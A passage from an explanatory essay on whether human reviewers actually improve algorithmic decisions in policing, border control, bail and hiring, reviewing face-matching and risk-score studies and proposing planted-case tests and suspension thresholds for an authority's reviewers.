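The suspicious reviewer catches the most errors but has the worst overall result, because 210 of the 300 overrides replace a correct answer with a wrong one. An authority that tested its staff only on cases the system got wrong would rate this reviewer best.

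Review improves accuracy only if reviewers correct more errors than they create, which gets harder as software improves. If the software makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and a reviewer corrects half of them, the reviewer can overturn up to 50 of the 900 correct outputs (5.6%) before doing net harm. If a new version makes only 10 errors and the reviewer still corrects half, that limit falls to 5 of the 990 correct outputs (0.5%). An authority should therefore repeat its tests after every major update.

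Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, so the authority should report separately how often reviewers miss the system's errors and how often they overturn its correct outputs. When reviewers see only flagged cases, the only errors they can catch are false positives, and the only correct outputs they can overturn are true positives.

### How well professionals compare faces

Reviewers can correct a face match only if they can tell similar faces apart. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested this ability without any software to influence the reviewer. Students walked up to the desks of 30 passport officers in Sydney, who had ten seconds to decide whether a photograph on a laptop showed the person in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else and rejected 6% of the valid ones.

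A real impostor would probably have been harder to spot. The valid photographs were only a few days old, and each false one had to come from a small and varied group of students. Real fraudsters can look for a document whose owner resembles them.

In a second test, 27 officers compared new photographs with ones taken two years earlier or with official ID photographs of unknown age. They did no better overall than 38 students, although they took much longer. On a standard face-matching test, officers scored 79.2%, compared with 81.3% for the general population. Length of service made no difference in any of the tests. White and colleagues suggest that officers don't learn from experience because they rarely find out whether they were right. But individual officers varied widely: some made no mistakes, while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing would give 50%.

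The task becomes harder when software has chosen the faces. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used real Australian passport photographs to produce candidate lists of eight faces. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant in the list or decide that the applicant wasn't there. The 24 passport officers who checked such lists for their jobs were right 48.1% of the time, and 48 untrained people were right 47.6%.

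Half of the lists did not include the applicant, so someone who always answered "not there" would have scored 50%, slightly more than the officers, without ever finding a fraudster. This is another reason not to judge reviewers by overall accuracy alone.

Seven specialist examiners did much better, at 69.1%. They picked the wrong face less often than the other officers but missed the right one about as often. For police work, fewer wrong picks matter more than fewer misses, because a wrong pick can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. Seven people are too few for a precise estimate, and the experiment can't show whether training, daily practice or natural ability made the difference. Still, the results show that groups with very different error rates can all fit the description "a trained officer checks every match".

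### What happens when reviewers see the computer's answer

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, studied how seeing a verdict changes people's judgement. They gave 376 volunteers a paper survey with 12 pairs of difficult faces and asked how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. Some volunteers saw no verdict. The others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair, and were told that either a computer or a human had supplied it. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one verdict and half saw the other, so the researchers could separate the effect of the verdict from that of the faces.

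| Label shown | Different people judged to be the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |

The labels barely changed overall accuracy. Volunteers could tell the faces apart about equally well with and without a label, but a "same person" label made them accept a weaker resemblance as a match. Labels from a human and from a computer had nearly the same effect, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone than a computer's.

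This matters for police because officers usually see a face only after software has proposed it as a match. Even if the screen hides the software's verdict until the reviewer has answered, the reviewer knows that the software raised an alert. Telling reviewers that some cases are tests would give them a reason to doubt that every alert is genuine.

The volunteers had no time limit and nothing at stake, so the effect may be larger or smaller for police. But *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites a field study of live facial recognition in London in which police thought the computer's matches were correct three times as often as they really were.

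### Errors that reviewers seldom see

In most laboratory tests, half of the face pairs show different people. Impostors are much rarer in practice, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite an earlier experiment in which participants missed about 25% of mismatched faces when half of the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only one in ten were.

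Mueller and colleagues used 160 pairs of faces with only 16 mismatches, and showed participants the output of a real face recognition system that got every pair right. Participants knew that the system had been more than 99.9% accurate on similar faces, but none of them matched its perfect score. They also had only weak insight into their own performance, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that the review works.

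In the time-pressure experiment by Hua and colleagues, the system's advice raised participants' average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but the system alone was right on 72 of the 78 pairs. A participant who accepted every answer would have made 6 mistakes. The average participant made about 16, because participants overturned many of the system's correct answers.

The results suggest that an authority gains little by asking an average employee to repeat the software's comparison, but they are no reason for police to remove the reviewer, who can look for evidence beyond the two faces. Hua and colleagues cite earlier research in which statistically combining separate human and computer judgements gave better results than either alone. That method could improve a list of leads, but an officer would still have to decide whether to make an arrest, because the person arrested needs an explanation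 that a formula can't provide.

### Risk scores and the people who use them

Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran several online experiments in which members of the public predicted whether defendants would reoffend or miss court. According to Green's summary, a risk score could improve people's predictions, but when they departed from it, they were usually wrong to do so. They were also poor at judging how accurate the score was, and used it in racially biased ways. Explaining the score did not help them use it better. Green and Chen later found that seeing a score made people give risk more weight relative to other considerations, such as the harm of detention to a defendant.

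In experiments like these, researchers can compare predictions with what the defendants did, because they use old cases in which courts released the defendant. Real decisions are harder to assess, because nobody finds out whether a defendant kept in jail would have come back to court.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history to recommend either cash bail, a deposit the person must pay to get out of jail, or release without a deposit. The judge received the recommendation in randomly selected cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 948 cases with the recommendation and 943 without it.

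A simplified example shows how their method works. Suppose a judge handles two random groups of 1,000 people each and sees the score only for the second group. In the first group, the judge releases 700 people, of whom 600 return to court and 100 don't. In the second, the judge releases 720, of whom 630 return and 90 don't. Because the groups are random, about the same number in each would have returned if released. The judge therefore jailed about 30 fewer people unnecessarily in the second group, even though nobody knows how many of those in jail would have returned. The judge also released 10 fewer people who didn't return, so the score prevented about 40 mistakes in total.

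The real trial found no such improvement. The judge's decisions differed from the tool's recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge couldn't see it and 24.5% when the judge could. Seeing the recommendation therefore had some influence on the judge, but the rate of mistakes stayed the same. The tool alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would not have offended. The judge's departures from the tool's recommendations made the final decisions better than the tool's own, unlike in the face-matching experiments.

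Green cites contrary evidence from other American courts, where judges often overrode recommendations to release people and made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same score. The results may differ because the judges, the tools and local policy differ. An authority therefore can't rely on a trial done elsewhere to show that its own reviewers improve decisions.

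Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research up to 2025 in *Man and Machine* and conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They report high override rates but little evidence on when overrides help. Judges can see things a score leaves out, such as remorse, but can also react to irrelevant details, such as a defendant's manner. In studies, pretrial tools scored 0.64 to 0.73 at telling higher-risk from lower-risk people, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, so a well-informed reviewer would have plenty of mistakes to correct.

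### Following advice selectively

Reviewers may also accept a system's advice only when it suits their existing views. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this "selective adherence" in the Netherlands, in research published in 2023. In an experiment with 904 people, participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers did not find the same pattern among 1,345 civil servants. They suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused many parents of childcare benefit fraud. If so, that alertness may fade, and an authority would need to keep testing its reviewers.

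European Commission researchers Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied discrimination in hiring and lending in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They asked 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some participants had no AI advice. Others had advice from a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" model, which used neither. The researchers told these participants which kind of model they had.

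The professionals were no less likely to follow the discriminatory model than the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, and they favoured men with the discriminatory one. The fair model did not remove bias over nationality. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it, so their review added human bias to whatever bias the software had.

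Most participants would have earned more by always following either model, but they often overrode it. Over-reliance was therefore not the main problem, so warning participants to trust the software less would not have solved it. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's summary of the research, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers clear guidelines on overriding and data on their own performance.

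National security decisions may involve a different mix of trust and distrust. In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reported an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public, so soldiers and border officers may behave differently. But if a little knowledge does create overconfidence in AI, an authority should test its reviewers after a short training course rather than assume it helped.

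### Green's case for demanding evidence first

Green examined 41 laws, policies and official documents that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. None requires agencies to test, before introducing a system, whether people can oversee it.

Green argues that rules requiring human review can fail and can also do harm. If legislators believe a person will catch the mistakes, they may approve a system they would otherwise reject as too inaccurate. The rules also shift blame to the reviewer. After Robert Williams's wrongful arrest, Detroit's police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation, which he called horrible. The detective had made serious mistakes, but police leaders and suppliers had chosen to deploy the software.

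Green also sees a contradiction in how courts defend risk scores. In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a score in sentencing, and upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without it. Green argues that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that must not change any.

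Green proposes that an agency should first justify using the algorithm at all. Some uses, including police facial recognition, would be prohibited. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should make the decision without it. If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency would test the combination in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the staff who will use it. The agency would publish the results and could introduce the system only if the public or an elected body approved it. Monitoring would continue afterwards.

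One objection is that Green's evidence is more mixed than the conclusion suggests. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many mistaken risk scores, as Green acknowledges, and specialist face examiners clearly outperform other reviewers. These exceptions show that some forms of review can work, but they also support Green's demand for tests, because an authority can't tell in advance whether its own staff will correct errors too.

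Another objection is that if officials already make poor decisions, waiting for proof delays a better tool and harms the people those officials misjudge in the meantime. An agency can reduce the delay by having its staff use the tool on closed cases while current decisions continue without it. Requiring public approval is more difficult in security work because a detailed report might help smugglers avoid being flagged. The agency could publish its error rates and show the test cases only to an independent inspector.

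Supporters of human review can also say that it has purposes besides accuracy, such as giving a person who faces deportation a hearing. This is a good reason to keep human reviewers, but it isn't evidence that they correct errors. An agency that claims they do should have to prove it.

Finally, Green warns that even perfect reviewers could make an unjust system look respectable. Showing that reviewers are accurate does not answer the objection that the system should not be used at all.

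### A test for an authority's own reviewers

| Part of the test | What the authority does | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cases | Adds cases with known answers, some right and some wrong, to the normal queue | How reviewers handle kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Blind second review | Has another person decide a random sample of real cases without seeing the software's output or the first decision | Which answer is right, if both reviewers make the same mistake |
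| Results by group | Compares errors caught and correct outputs overturned by ethnicity, sex, nationality and age where the law allows | The cause of a difference, or whether a small one is real |
| Feedback | Explains to reviewers which planted cases they got wrong | Whether they have improved, until they face new cases |
| Suspension threshold | Stops acting on the system's output if results fall below a standard set in advance | Whether the system should be in use at all |

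White and colleagues suggested in 2015 that inserting known matches into real candidate lists might be necessary to measure reviewers' errors accurately. For a face search, the authority could use photographs of volunteers who look alike. For a watchlist, it could invent a traveller who shares a name and birth year with a wanted person. Reviewers should know that the queue contains test cases but not which ones they are. The system must intercept each test case after the reviewer answers, so that a wrong approval can't send officers after a volunteer.

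The planted errors should be as difficult as real ones. Mueller and colleagues report that people and face recognition software tend to struggle with the same pairs of faces, so pairing two random strangers would make the test too easy. Mistakes the authority has already confirmed are a better source. Planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones, because reviewers who see a mistake every few minutes will look harder than usual.

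The test takes a long time when planted errors are rare. Suppose ten reviewers each handle 60 cases a day, one case in 100 is planted, and half of the planted cases are wrong. The reviewers would then see three planted errors a day, so collecting 400 would take 134 working days. A small border post might never collect enough alone, but it could pool its results with other posts that use the same software and procedure. Pooling would give a reliable average but could hide a post where nobody checks anything.

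Risk scores need a different kind of planted case because, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, the true answer is often unknown. The authority can plant a factual error, such as another person's conviction or a missed hearing whose notice went to the wrong address. This tests whether reviewers read the file and correct the facts behind the score. The authority would need a trial like the one in Wisconsin, in which officers see the score in a random selection of cases, to find out whether the score improves decisions.

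Blind second review covers real cases, including those in which the first reviewer agreed with the software. If the two reviewers disagree, a third person with more evidence, such as fingerprints, should settle the case. Two reviewers who agree may both have been misled by the same lookalike, so the authority should also look for outside evidence in some cases where they agree.

Comparing how often reviewers catch errors for different groups requires many test cases for each group. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted false matches of Black people, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. If the difference from another group isn't statistically significant, the authority shouldn't treat that as proof of equal treatment. It should plant more false matches of Black people.

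Feedback should come soon after the decision, while the reviewer still remembers the case. White and colleagues describe the improvements from feedback as promising but modest, and expect larger gains from choosing staff who are good at comparing faces. The authority can also use the planted cases to identify the weakest performers and move them to other work. It should score reviewers on cases where the system was right as well as cases where it was wrong, or they will protect themselves by overriding more often.

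### When to suspend the system

The authority should set the threshold before it sees any results, based on how much harm it is prepared to accept. Suppose a face search produces 200 false matches a month and the authority decides that its reviewers may miss no more than 50. The reviewers must then catch at least 75% of the false matches.

If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, they appear to pass, but with a sample that small their true rate could plausibly be as low as 71%. If they catch 320 of 400, their true rate is unlikely to be below 76%. Where a mistake can lead to an arrest, the authority should require the lowest plausible rate to exceed the pass threshold. If a mistake would lead only to a question at a passport desk, the authority could accept the measured rate and keep testing.

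The number of errors that get past reviewers depends on the software as well as on the share they catch. If an update doubled the false matches to 400 a month, reviewers who still caught 80% would let 80 through, well over the limit. The threshold should therefore apply to both the share caught and the estimated number missed. It should also limit how many correct outputs reviewers overturn, so that they can't pass by rejecting almost everything.

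If reviewers fail the test, officers should stop acting on the system's output. Removing the reviewers and leaving the software running would let every error through. Someone outside the unit should make that decision, since the unit's managers may depend on the system to meet their targets. In the meantime, staff can return to the earlier procedure or use the output only in cases where independent evidence already exists.

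Suspension doesn't help people whose cases the same reviewers have already decided. The authority should reopen the decisions these reviewers have made since they last passed the test, starting with the cases of people still in detention.
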